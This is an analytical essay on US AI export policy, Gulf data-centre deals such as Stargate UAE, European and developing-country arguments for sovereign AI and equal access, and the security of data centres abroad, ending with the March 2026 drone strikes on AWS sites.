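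On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the partners as Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the UAE. Five of the nine (India, Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the UAE) had faced caps on chip imports under the Diffusion Rule, and no EU country signed. The list fairly reflects how the administration's idea of a partner differs from its predecessor's.

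The signatories promise much less than the declaration's name suggests. Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact* (2026) describes a "common understanding" of which technologies and infrastructure are sensitive and need protection, and five proposed working groups on subjects such as AI adoption and supply-chain cooperation. The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). It leaves separate deals to settle who owns, operates or may use a particular data centre.

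Signing the declaration also doesn't exempt a country from American export controls. Four days after Singapore signed, a US rule took effect that added it to the countries whose chip imports need a licence. In *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily accused the signatories of building an "exclusive small circle" and blockading the AI supply chain. The group does exclude China, but the declaration is hardly a blockade, because it contains no trade restrictions.

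### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI started its own programme in May 2025, in coordination with the US government. It offers to help a country build domestic data centres, to adapt ChatGPT to local languages and public services, and to set up a fund for local start-ups. In exchange, the partner country is asked to invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project in the United States, as well as to pay for computing power at home.

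Ownership also varies. In Stargate UAE, the first project, the Emirati AI company G42 pays for and owns the campus, while Chavez expects OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies to run the AI systems inside. In July 2025, OpenAI announced a site in Norway that two European companies, Nscale and Aker, would each half own, with OpenAI as a customer. Under both plans, the host country gets a local data centre and a service that OpenAI can withdraw, but not its own copy of OpenAI's best model.

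The company's language about democracy fits Norway better than the UAE, a federation of monarchies. Chavez accepts that the Gulf partners are not democracies but thinks deals with them can still spread democratic values if they include rules on transparency, accountability and security. Whether a deal does so depends on its contract, and most of the contracts are secret.

### How much control the United States keeps

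Chavez compared four Gulf deals as they stood in October 2025. In two of them, the Saudi partner is HUMAIN, an AI company owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund.

| Deal | Who owns the site | Who runs the AI systems | Known US oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 (UAE) | G42 | Microsoft | Chip licences and a binding agreement between the companies |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | American companies, as planned | A US–UAE partnership with details still to settle |
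| Amazon and HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | Not disclosed | Amazon runs the cloud; HUMAIN runs its own models | Ordinary export controls |
| Nvidia and HUMAIN (Saudi Arabia) | HUMAIN | HUMAIN | Ordinary export controls |

All four deals count as exports of American AI, but they give Washington very different powers. In the first, Microsoft runs the cloud, a joint committee is supposed to check compliance every quarter, and Microsoft can take disputes to arbitration in London. Even these terms appear to cover only the systems Microsoft runs, so G42 can run other projects outside them. In the last, Nvidia delivers chips and HUMAIN decides how to use them, within the terms of the export licence. Chavez expected licences for both countries to ban Chinese technology and staff and to give the United States inspection rights.

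Exports therefore let the United States see how American AI is used abroad only where an American company operates the systems or inspectors visit. Chavez found no central US body that monitors how foreign sites use American AI. IANS reported that officials at the Commerce and State Departments have also warned of staff shortages as their commercial work expands, and it's hard to see who would monitor 33 consortia and their customers.

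Chavez also describes a slower problem, which the brief calls "drift". An operator licensed for 100,000 chips later adds a few thousand more, then extra cooling, then another building. Each step looks minor and seems to comply with the rules, but after several years the site is much larger than the one American officials reviewed. Reviewing the whole site again when it passes a certain size would remedy this, but the executive order does not require it.

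Chavez still favours exporting, because leaving these markets to China would hurt the United States more. The brief recommends that close allies with reliable courts and a record of compliance get advanced chips by default, with basic safeguards. Other countries would get narrower access and stricter monitoring, or no access if the main risks can't be reduced. This is looser than the Diffusion Rule for many countries, but much stricter than selling to anyone who signs a declaration.

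### Can the United States build enough at home?

Supporters of wide export often add that the United States has no choice, because it can't build data centres fast enough at home. Waits of up to seven years for a grid connection in northern Virginia lend this some support, as does public opinion. AFP's *Trump attacks AI data centre critics* (2026) reports polls showing that most Americans now oppose building data centres. In July 2026 New York's governor imposed a moratorium on new ones while legislators studied their effects (Griffing, *Trump Pushes Hard For Data Centers*, 2026).

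The November 2026 elections made opposition to data centres harder to ignore. By then, voters in 13 states had decided 53 ballot measures on data centres and favoured limits in 52 of them, according to Ballotpedia figures cited in *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026). Those votes aren't a sample of national opinion, since such measures mostly reach the ballot where people are already angry. But companies need local permits, and ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026) calls the opposition that blocks those permits a bottleneck.

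Recent construction suggests, however, that the United States can build large data centres quickly at home. Carnegie estimates that a good American site takes only two months longer to bring into operation than one in the UAE. OpenAI's Abilene site received its first chips about a year after construction began. Elon Musk's AI company says it took 122 days in 2024 to turn an old Memphis factory into a data centre with 100,000 chips. The five largest AI sites in the world are all American, and AI's expected demand for power is still a small share of what the country generates.

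Companies can also get around the grid queue by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines, as Musk's company did in Memphis. This tends to cost more than grid power, but Carnegie's figures suggest that it's often worth it. If the loss from delay builds up evenly, dividing the cost of a doubled electricity price by the cost of a year's delay gives the break-even point:

$441 million ÷ $543 million per year ≈ 0.8 years, or about ten months

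A company facing a longer wait than that would do better to pay double for electricity from the start. This calculation depends on Carnegie's assumption of high revenue from AI. Turbines also have long order backlogs, and neighbours object to the air pollution. Still, the seven-year queue in Virginia need not delay access to computing power by seven years.

Local bans mostly move data centres elsewhere. A company that can't build in New York can go to Texas, and Trump listed Alabama, Florida, Texas and Arizona as states that wanted the business. Statewide bans in the places with the most power would be harder to get around. Congress may also make building easier. Daly and Cooper (2026) reported in *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* that the day before Trump's news conference of 20 November, the Senate approved a bipartisan bill to speed up permits for power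 plants and transmission lines and sent it to the House.

Projects in partner countries can face public opposition too. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. On this evidence, the United States can build most of what it needs at home, though at higher cost and with more political trouble than the companies would like, so the case for exporting has to rest on what it achieves abroad.

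### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026, ten days before the export programme was due to open for new applications, Trump told reporters at the White House, "We're not going to allow companies to build data centers in other countries." Mollman (2026) reports in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* that he immediately qualified this, saying companies could still build abroad but would face "a tremendous tax".

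Trump said that otherwise "China will take all of them", without explaining how. He said his administration would stop a proposed data centre in Finland, a NATO member that had been in the Diffusion Rule's top tier. He acknowledged that he hadn't yet told his officials about the plan. No rule or bill backed his threat, and he didn't say how large the tax would be, when it would start or which companies would pay it. As Bragg points out, the Constitution gives Congress the power to tax, and Democrats had just won control of Congress.

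The remarks fit Trump's argument at home. In August he wrote that communities that refused data centres would end up "backwards and poor", and on 20 November he again urged Americans to accept them and make the developers pay. According to *Trump Defends Data Centers, Threatens to Tax Companies That Build Them Outside* (Rainey, 2026), he also wants the most advanced AI to remain in American hands.

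They are harder to fit with a policy of selling full sets of AI technology to the world. Washington could reconcile the two by letting American companies sell equipment abroad while discouraging them from building and running the sites. But in Chavez's comparison, that arrangement gives it the least control. Depending on how Congress wrote it, a tax on American builders could apply to a Microsoft data centre in Finland but not to a Saudi company that buys Nvidia chips and runs them itself. Essaid (2026), in *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*, suggests that uncertainty about US policy could give Gulf technology companies an edge.

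A full ban would also conflict with ordinary business needs. Bragg's report includes a comment from a colleague, Ina Fried, that American companies often need sites abroad to keep services reliable and to obey laws on where they process data. Even the threat of a ban gives governments a reason to hesitate before relying on American AI for the next decade, because the president promised at a press conference, without warning his own staff, to block a project in a friendly country.

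### Does dependence buy alignment?

Supporters of wide export hope that a country that relies on American AI will pay more attention to American wishes. G42 is the best example so far. Around the time of its 2024 deal with Microsoft, it removed Huawei equipment and sold its stakes in Chinese technology companies. Chavez notes that the agreement didn't require either step. G42 gave up Chinese partners to improve its chances of getting American technology.

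But G42 was still waiting for most of its chips. A supplier has the most influence before it delivers, and afterwards it has to rely on the threat to stop. That threat works only if the customer believes Washington would carry it out, which gets harder to believe as the deals grow. Chavez warns that revoking licences is politically difficult and financially costly, and that it comes only after the damage is done. Gulf investors also fund American AI companies, which may then lobby Washington on the investors' behalf. Chavez writes that this could "invert leverage", making the supplier the one afraid of a break.

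Suppose instead that the threat is believable. The customer then has good reason to prepare for it. Take a country that would lose $10 billion if Washington cut it off, and that puts the chance of this at 5% a year. Over four years, roughly the working life of a set of chips, the chance of at least one cut-off is:

1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 18.5%

The expected loss is about $1.85 billion, so the country could sensibly spend up to that much on a backup that would fully protect it. If it thought the yearly chance of a cut-off was only 1%, the backup would be worth about $390 million. The figures are invented, but in general a more believable threat makes the customer more obedient today and more willing to pay for a backup. Once the country has a backup, a cut-off would cost it less than $10 billion, and the threat would have less influence over it. The US order of June 2026 that restricted two Anthropic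 models will have raised many governments' estimates of the risk.

Countries can hedge against dependence on America and still buy American technology. France's Bleu cloud service uses Microsoft's technology, and in Germany T-Systems works with Google Cloud, both under arrangements meant to satisfy local demands for control. Such deals keep much of the revenue in America but make it harder for Washington to use the technology to pressure other governments. That should satisfy supporters of exports who care mainly about market share, but it should worry those who want influence abroad, because the countries best able to afford a backup, such as France and the UAE, are also the ones whose alignment with America matters most.

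Washington could reassure its customers by promising a steady supply, with fixed rules and long notice of changes. A promise it couldn't break would remove most of their reason to hedge, but also its leverage over them. The Trump administration has so far offered partners neither a firm guarantee nor a clear account of what would get them cut off.

The case for wide export also relies on two conflicting claims, that America has to build abroad and that it can credibly threaten to pull out of Abu Dhabi. If American companies badly need Gulf power and money, the Gulf has leverage over the United States and the threat isn't very convincing. The threat is more convincing if the companies can build enough in Texas, but then America doesn't have to build abroad. The building record suggests that they can build enough in Texas, at least while the state remains willing.

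## The case for equal access and national independence

Supporters of tight controls and supporters of wide export both base their arguments on what is good for the United States. Other governments affected by these policies object on grounds of fairness and independence, often in the same speech. They argue that if AI brings large gains in health, science and income, a country's share of them shouldn't depend on whose ally it is. They also argue that a government doesn't fully control its hospitals or tax offices if they run on a service that a foreign company or president can switch off.

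A policy can make access to AI more equal without making countries more independent, or the reverse. Giving everyone in Malawi a free subscription to the best American model would make access much fairer, but it would leave Malawi more dependent than it is now. The UAE can buy itself considerable independence without anyone in Malawi benefiting. The two aims also compete for money, since a health ministry that buys its own servers has less to spend on AI in its clinics.

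### Fairness

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, has been the most prominent advocate of the fairness claim. In a speech in Geneva in July 2026 (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*), he pointed out that penicillin took decades to reach the villages that needed it most, and that electricity still hasn't reached everyone after a century. AI could spread faster because it makes expertise easy to copy. For example, a rural clinic with no radiologist can have a scan read in minutes. If so, a country that goes without AI does so largely because of decisions about money and permission, and people can fairly ask who made them. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres said AI's future could not be "left to the whims of a few billionaires" (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026).

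Developing countries want more than access to AI systems. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes" in place of declarations. Its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance July 2026* (2026) tied progress to closing gaps in connectivity, energy, compute and finance. Fudan University reported that Minette Libom Li Likeng, Cameroon's telecommunications minister, argued at a conference in Shanghai that global governance must not marginalise developing countries. Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN dialogue in Geneva. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* describes a shift there from access towards the capacity to develop and govern AI, which begins to turn the argument for fairness into one for independence.

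Sharing the benefits of AI has broad support in principle. The New Delhi Declaration (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026) has 92 endorsers, including the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. They agreed that AI's promise "is best realized only when its benefits are shared by humanity". They also took note of a voluntary, non-binding charter on access to AI resources, which is subject to "national laws". Those laws include American export controls, so the United States could endorse the declaration without loosening them.

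The proposed funding is small. Guterres has called for a $3 billion fund, with voluntary contributions, to help developing countries. That is about 0.6% of private investment in AI infrastructure, which he told the Geneva meeting had approached half a trillion dollars in the previous year. Split among 100 countries, the fund would give each $30 million. At the price of OpenAI's site in Abilene, about $32 billion for a gigawatt, that would buy roughly one megawatt of capacity, or a few hundred advanced chips. A few universities and ministries could run open models on that, but not train a frontier model. The UN's stated goal is a floor, a "minimum irreducible AI capacity" for every country, according to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*.

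China has made the fairness claim official policy. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a keynote in Shanghai in July, Xi (2026) called on countries to prevent a "new historical injustice in AI" and to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". He named no country, but the second phrase fits American export controls well. China also launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which sits outside the UN system. Its 29 founding members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Ethiopia and Cameroon, according to Caixin Global's *China Launches Shanghai-Based AI Governance Body With 29 Founding Nations* (2026).

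Xi's specific promises were modest: 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Divided among 100 countries, the training places come to about ten per country each year. Xi gave no figure for computing power, though a government plan issued the same day calls for "more inclusive intelligent computing services", according to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026).

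China's larger contribution is its open-weight models. Guterres (2026) called China's open-source strategy "an enormous global success" in *Technology that will shape the future of humanity*, a speech also given in Shanghai. A commentary in Asia Times describes WAICO as fairly conventional great-power diplomacy. That seems right, but China's motive matters less for the models than for the training places, because Beijing chooses who gets the places and can stop offering them, but can't take back a model that a university in Addis Ababa has already downloaded.

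### What AI companies have promised

The leading American companies have made promises similar to the fairness claim. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". It defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Anthropic says it develops AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Yet OpenAI doesn't offer its services in China, Russia or Iran, and Anthropic excludes similar places.

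The promises concern benefit rather than access. A patient in Iran who has never had an AI account could still benefit from a drug that researchers in Boston discovered with AI. OpenAI's charter also commits the company to avoid uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power. That commitment is a good reason to refuse access to an autocrat's security service, but a much weaker reason to refuse it to a student living under the autocrat's rule.

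Dario Amodei has written most openly about the tension. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he hopes for enormous gains in health and income in poor countries, but is less confident that the gains will reach them than that AI can produce them. He also favours a coalition of democracies that would deny chips to adversaries and offer AI's benefits to a growing number of countries in exchange for their support. He thinks this is the safest way to eventually bring the benefits to everyone. Until then, access would be a reward for political alignment, which is what people who argue for fair access object to. Someone who accepts Amodei's view of the danger from autocracies may think the delay is worth it, but the people waiting would have had no say in that decision.

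A company also can't guarantee access to its models if its government can forbid it. White reported in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty* that Anthropic appeared before a European Parliament committee in July 2026 to discuss American control over access, a month after Washington restricted two of Anthropic's models.

### Independence

European governments have had fairly easy access to American AI, so their arguments are mostly about independence. European cloud providers' share of their home market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there, while three foreign companies hold over 70%, according to the explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's proposed *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). The Commission worries that foreign law could force those companies to hand over data, and that a decision made abroad could interrupt their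 services.

Both worries have some basis. Under the US CLOUD Act, American authorities can demand data from American companies even when it is stored in Europe. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026) describes how officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost access to Visa, Mastercard and Amazon's marketplace after the Trump administration sanctioned them in February 2025. The June 2026 order cut off access to AI itself, a possibility that "almost nobody took seriously" until it happened, Marc Warner, chief executive of the AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, replied to Washington that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026).

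Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, gives an economic version of the argument. Some Europeans propose a trade in which America supplies the models, Europe supplies its factories and industrial data, and the two share the profits. Caffarra thinks Europe would lose. To be useful in a factory, a model has to take in designs, prices, contracts and correspondence. Profits go to whoever has more bargaining power, which depends on having alternatives. Once a manufacturer has rebuilt its processes around one supplier's model, it has no alternatives, and Caffarra doesn't expect a contract to protect it for long. Europe has already been through this with app stores and search engines.

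This argument is persuasive for a manufacturer with a single supplier, but less so for one that can switch models, which is often easier than leaving an app store. How hard it is to switch depends on how much of the manufacturer's own software and data the supplier holds.

*Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) argues that the fear of a cut-off is overblown. On this account, the June order was a hasty response to an alleged jailbreak (a way round a model's safeguards), using the only tool available. A White House that wanted to coerce Europe could do it in ways that hurt its own most profitable companies less. That may well be right about Washington's motives, but if Europe can lose a service by accident, staying on good terms with Washington won't protect it. Reiners proposes an American guarantee of access. The EU's most senior digital official made that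 his main request when he went to Washington to sign the EU up to Pax Silica, but he did not get it.

### The steps of sovereign AI

"Sovereign AI" covers arrangements that differ a great deal in what they protect against. The table runs from the cheapest to the most expensive.

| Step | What the country gains | What stays foreign |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company stores data locally | Data on home soil | Operator, software, model, chips |
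| A foreign company accepts local controls | Barriers to foreign access and shutdown | Ownership, updates, model, chips |
| A local company owns and runs the data centre | An operator with no foreign parent | Chips, much of the software, often the model |
| Local machines run an open-weight model | A copy that no supplier can withdraw | Chips, many security fixes, the next version |
| The country trains its own model | Control of the model's data, languages and upgrades | Chips |

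The Commission's proposal would write the first three steps into law, as levels of assurance for sensitive public contracts. At level 1, a European subsidiary of an American company can qualify if it keeps the data in the EU. At level 2, the provider must show that no foreign state can reach the data or stop the service. Level 3 bars foreign-controlled providers, with an exception for approved countries, and level 4 extends the bar to the provider's components and products. Propp reports that the Commission estimates about 70% of public contracts would need only level 1, another 20% level 2, fewer than 10% level 3, and roughly 1% level 4. So the plan leaves most of the public market open to American companies, if they can meet the conditions.

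At Level 2, the European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) would require a provider to block remote features that could disrupt the service, and to have a plan for replacing foreign software if another government restricts it. This is the hard level for American-owned providers, because their parent companies must obey American law. Encryption can protect stored files from the company that stores them, but it helps less with AI because a model normally needs the unencrypted question to answer it. A finance ministry that asks a foreign-run model for help with a currency crisis reveals its concerns to the operator, wherever the server is. A Lawfare article calls the "sovereign" cloud services that Microsoft, Amazon and Google now sell "disingenuous".

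A locally owned cloud company has no foreign parent, but it can still face foreign legal demands. The French company OVH has acknowledged that it complies with the CLOUD Act, and Canadian prosecutors have ordered it to supply data. The annexes also exclude hardware from all four levels, so a data centre full of Nvidia chips could in principle meet the highest one. Excluding hardware is probably the only workable choice, since Europe has no substitute for those chips, but it leaves out the part that Washington controls most tightly.

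An open-weight model on local machines does the most to prevent a sudden cut-off, but both the model and the machines age. Suppose a country has bought chips at a steady rate, each chip lasts five years, and its supplier then stops selling. Two years later the country still has 60% of its computing power:

1 − 2/5 = 60%

Five years later it has none. Independence at this step gives it several years to find another supplier. For a hospital system, that is much better than the few hours' notice an internet service might give.

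### The UAE's several suppliers

The UAE has gone further than most countries in drawing on American, European and Chinese AI. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and OpenAI is the anchor of Stargate UAE. According to *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (Alexander, 2026), that site is planned to fill one gigawatt of a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. The state-linked fund MGX has invested in Mistral, the leading French AI developer. In 2025 an Abu Dhabi university and G42 launched K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen and run on hardware from the American company Cerebras.

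Kuewor, in *The UAE's Stargate project hints at how AI can be integrated*, presents Stargate as national infrastructure and evidence that "sovereignty is still possible". Ownership of the campus supports that, but the plan is for American companies to run the AI systems inside it. It helps to ask what the UAE would have left after each possible break:

| Break | What the UAE keeps | What it loses |
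|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws its models | Local machines it owns, Mistral's models, K2 Think | OpenAI's best models |
| Alibaba stops publishing weights | The Qwen versions it already has | Future versions |
| Washington stops chip exports | Chips already installed and under its control | Growth, and in time replacements |

The UAE can draw on several suppliers of AI models but depends almost entirely on American chips. Mistral's models and Qwen are a backup for OpenAI's, but at any large scale all three run on American chips in the UAE, so a chip ban would eventually hurt them all. Building on Qwen, which is Chinese, also carries a political risk. G42 gave up its Huawei equipment to please Washington, and Washington could decide that Chinese models have to go too, although no contract appears to forbid them so far.

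Few countries could copy this. Alexander notes that, before the Iran war, the International Monetary Fund expected the UAE to run budget surpluses totalling $158 billion over five years. At Abilene's price, that would pay for almost five gigawatt-scale sites.

### Repression, bans and cost

One objection to equal access is that it would also give AI to every country's police and security services. Iran, Russia and Myanmar are among the endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration, and a security service could read people's messages with the same model that helps a clinic read scans. Neither Guterres nor Xi has answered this objection. Guterres wants both human-rights limits on AI and open models that any country can adapt, but nobody can enforce a limit on a copy that a government runs on its own machines. Xi wants laws against abuse, but these are little use when the government that makes them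 is also the abuser.

The objection supports refusing ministries, police forces and the companies that serve them, but not a whole population. A blanket ban treats a nurse in Tehran like an officer of the Revolutionary Guard, who probably has better ways round it. Suppliers reply that they can't always tell the two apart, and that the state can compel its companies to share what they have. That argument is serious for a large corporate account or a shipment of chips. It is weak for a student's chatbot, and looks weaker given the companies' pledges to benefit all humanity. The UN's plans don't help these users much, because governments nominate the centres in its capacity-building network and the help would pass through the rulers who are the reason for the ban.

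The sharpest criticism of independence is about its cost. Helberg, the US under secretary of state behind Pax Silica, predicts in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* that dozens of governments will spend billions on copies of last year's technology, in markets too small to support them, and end up with "synchronized mediocrity". He cites 5G mobile networks as a precedent. The United States had no large maker of 5G equipment, so it bought the equipment from allies and prospered by building the software that ran on the networks.

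The point about duplication is sound. The 5G comparison is weaker, because a phone company owns its radio equipment and can keep it running for years after a quarrel with the seller, while a customer who uses a model over the internet has no equivalent to keep running. As Reiners observes, Helberg doesn't address why Europe wants independence. Still, many buyers share his priorities. In a survey by the cloud platform CUDO Compute, which Fortune cites, 43% of British organisations said cost and performance outweighed sovereignty when they chose where to run AI.

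Advocates of independence can partly answer the objection about cost. Countries can reserve the expensive steps for the services that most need them, as the Commission proposes, and use open-weight models for much of the rest. They can also pool machines and expertise in "compute coalitions", as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends, citing Brazil's plan to support 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners. Pooling could give a group of small countries a decent service that no single supplier can switch off, but it would not give them a frontier model or a chip industry, and it requires governments to rely on one another. The Gulf monarchies have more money for this than almost anyone, but Alexander finds no sign of a joint AI project among them.

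## Are data centres abroad safe? The evidence from the Gulf

People who want to keep frontier AI among allies think large data centres abroad are unsafe, while supporters of wide export think contracts and inspections can make them safe enough. Most of the evidence comes from the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States agreed to let the UAE and Saudi Arabia build some of the largest AI sites outside America. Ten months later, Iranian drones hit three data centres in the region.

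### What the May 2025 agreements promised

The UAE planned a five-gigawatt campus on about 26 square kilometres of Abu Dhabi, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Zanon (2026) calculates in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that the campus at full capacity could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. G42 is building the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, for OpenAI and Oracle to operate, according to Converge Digest. Reuters puts its cost at $30 billion, which is about twice Chavez's estimate and close to the cost of OpenAI's site in Abilene.

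The preliminary ceiling of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year was generous. At Abilene's ratio of roughly 100,000 chips to 200 megawatts, the whole campus would need:

5,000 MW ÷ 200 MW × 100,000 chips = 2.5 million chips

So the UAE could have filled it in five years. American companies were to install four-fifths of the chips. The Diffusion Rule's basic cap for the whole country had been 50,000 H100s over three years.

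In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and to invest in Stargate's American sites. The White House said the UAE had also committed to "stringent measures to prevent diversion", according to The Cipher Brief, but the administration didn't publish the terms. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf* questioned whether the administration had settled them.

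The Saudi plans were vaguer. HUMAIN was to receive 18,000 chips for a 500-megawatt data centre, according to Particle.news' *Trump Finalizes AI Export Deals with Gulf States*. At Abilene's ratio of power to chips, they would use less than a tenth of the site's power, so they must have been only a first delivery. HUMAIN mentioned 600,000 chips over three years, and the Middle East Institute puts the company's target at 1.9 gigawatts by 2030. HUMAIN would own and run its main sites, so Saudi Arabia had no equivalent of the UAE's four-fifths share for American companies.

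### What was running by December 2026

Very little of this was running 19 months later. The chips came slowly at first because each shipment still needed a licence. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for G42 and HUMAIN, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) reports that only a first batch, of unknown size, had reached G42 by July 2026. HUMAIN received at least some chips in December 2025, and some Saudi government services reportedly use them.

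Construction also fell behind. In December 2025 the head of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund, said the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, The National (2025) reported. More than 5,000 people were then working on the site. On 8 December 2026 G42's subsidiary Khazna announced that it had finished the two buildings for those 200 megawatts and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Commissioning means testing the power, cooling and machines before customers arrive. The first phase, which makes up 4% of the planned campus, was therefore more than two months late and not yet open. Nagraj's *UAE–US AI Campus* (2026) reported that Khazna was also about to hand over a separate 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman.

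It isn't certain that OpenAI will move in. *The Gulf’s AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reported in September that OpenAI still hadn't signed a lease, although it had planned to take 20% of the campus. OpenAI told Reuters the same month that it was making "good progress". Google and Microsoft are other possible tenants. G42 was in advanced talks with both in October 2025, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

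The war explains only part of the delay, because the chip licences were already late when it began. Satellite images suggest that building continued during the fighting. Official Emirati accounts call for some caution, since DW cites evidence from the investigative group Bellingcat that the authorities repeatedly played down the damage from Iranian drones.

### Theft of weights and chips

A data centre must hold a model's weights to run it, so a frontier model could be stolen from any site that serves it. Brookings lists foreign intelligence services, non-state groups and insiders as possible thieves. It also warns of sabotage and of covert access that would let an intruder watch or alter the model.

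A technician could carry weights out on a drive, or an intruder could send them out over the network. The second method is harder to spot at a busy site. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte and the site is writing a million answers at once, each at 100 words a second and six bytes a word. Its normal outgoing traffic is:

1,000,000 × 100 × 6 bytes = 600 megabytes a second

A thief who hid the weights in an extra 1% of outgoing traffic, or 6 megabytes a second, would have all of them in about two days. A training site serves no customers, so its operator can cap outgoing traffic far more tightly. But the weights there may belong to a model nobody outside the company has seen, which makes them more valuable.

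Public evidence of theft is thin. Neither Brookings nor Just Security cites a case of anyone stealing weights from a Gulf data centre, which is weak reassurance, because a company might not notice a theft and would have little reason to announce one. The worry rests mainly on the UAE's connections. Just Security mentions G42's reported ties to Huawei and warnings from American intelligence agencies about the country's wider relationship with China. Against that, DW cites a report by the International Institute for Strategic Studies that the UAE cut all its AI ties with China in 2023. (If it had, it is odd that Washington needed the same promise in 2025.)

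Much of this risk isn't specific to the Gulf. A hacker in another country can attack a data centre in Texas as easily as one in Abu Dhabi. Building abroad changes who works in the data centre, who guards it and who investigates after an attack. The UAE relies heavily on foreign staff. Just Security cites an estimate that only about 15% of its AI workforce studied in the country, compared with nearly 70% in the United States. That makes background checks harder, since employers need records from dozens of countries.

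Chips are harder to carry off unnoticed than model weights, but a foreign company can rent them instead. The Gulf licences limited Chinese customers' access to rented chips.

### Local law and the powers of the host

Brookings points out that even close allies can demand data or order changes to a system, and won't always use these powers in America's interest. It leaves the comparison of countries' laws to later papers and gives no example of a Gulf government using such a law against an American AI company.

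In the UAE, the written law may matter less than who owns the site. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, who controls G42, is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. If the security services wanted to look inside a G42 building, they might not need a court order. An American company running the machines could refuse and report the request to Washington, but its local staff would be in a difficult position. Emirati officials have reportedly promised to move G42's legal home to the United States. That would give American regulators more power over the company, but the building would remain within the Emirati state's reach.

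Seizing foreign machines would still be a drastic step for the UAE, which wants more foreign tenants. It also has less reason to do so now that its ministries and armed forces can buy their own AI chips without a US licence. That lowers the risk to American model weights but makes it harder for Washington to influence how the Emirati military uses AI.

### Leverage

A country that hosts data centres gains leverage over foreign companies that can't easily move their work elsewhere. Brookings compares the risk to Taiwan's position in chipmaking, a comparison it considers useful but imperfect. If American companies came to depend on training sites in the Gulf, the United States might have to promise to defend those sites.

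The sites currently give the UAE little of this leverage. The 200 megawatts at Stargate UAE equal about 1% of the capacity of the large AI sites that Epoch AI tracks. The full five-gigawatt campus would equal about a quarter of today's total, though that total will have grown by the time the campus is complete.

Gulf governments hoped for leverage of this kind. Shortly before the war, Semafor reported that Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations had called AI "the mother of all insurance policies", because Washington would protect Abu Dhabi if Google and Microsoft had enough at stake there. American investment didn't deter Iran, and Just Security argues that the Gulf states suffered the consequences of a war that Washington had chosen.

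Yet the UAE got what it wanted on chips in July 2026, when it hosted hardly any frontier computing. Its influence came from elsewhere, above all its help in the war and its money, so keeping data centres at home wouldn't by itself protect American policy from Gulf influence. Just Security also notes that the November 2025 chip approvals came after the UAE's national security adviser bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the Trump and Witkoff families. That order of events doesn't prove that the purchase influenced the approvals.

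### The strikes of 1 March 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the UAE, and another drone landed near an AWS data centre in Bahrain. Amazon said that the strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and that water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. The Uptime Institute, a data centre research body, described this as the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*.

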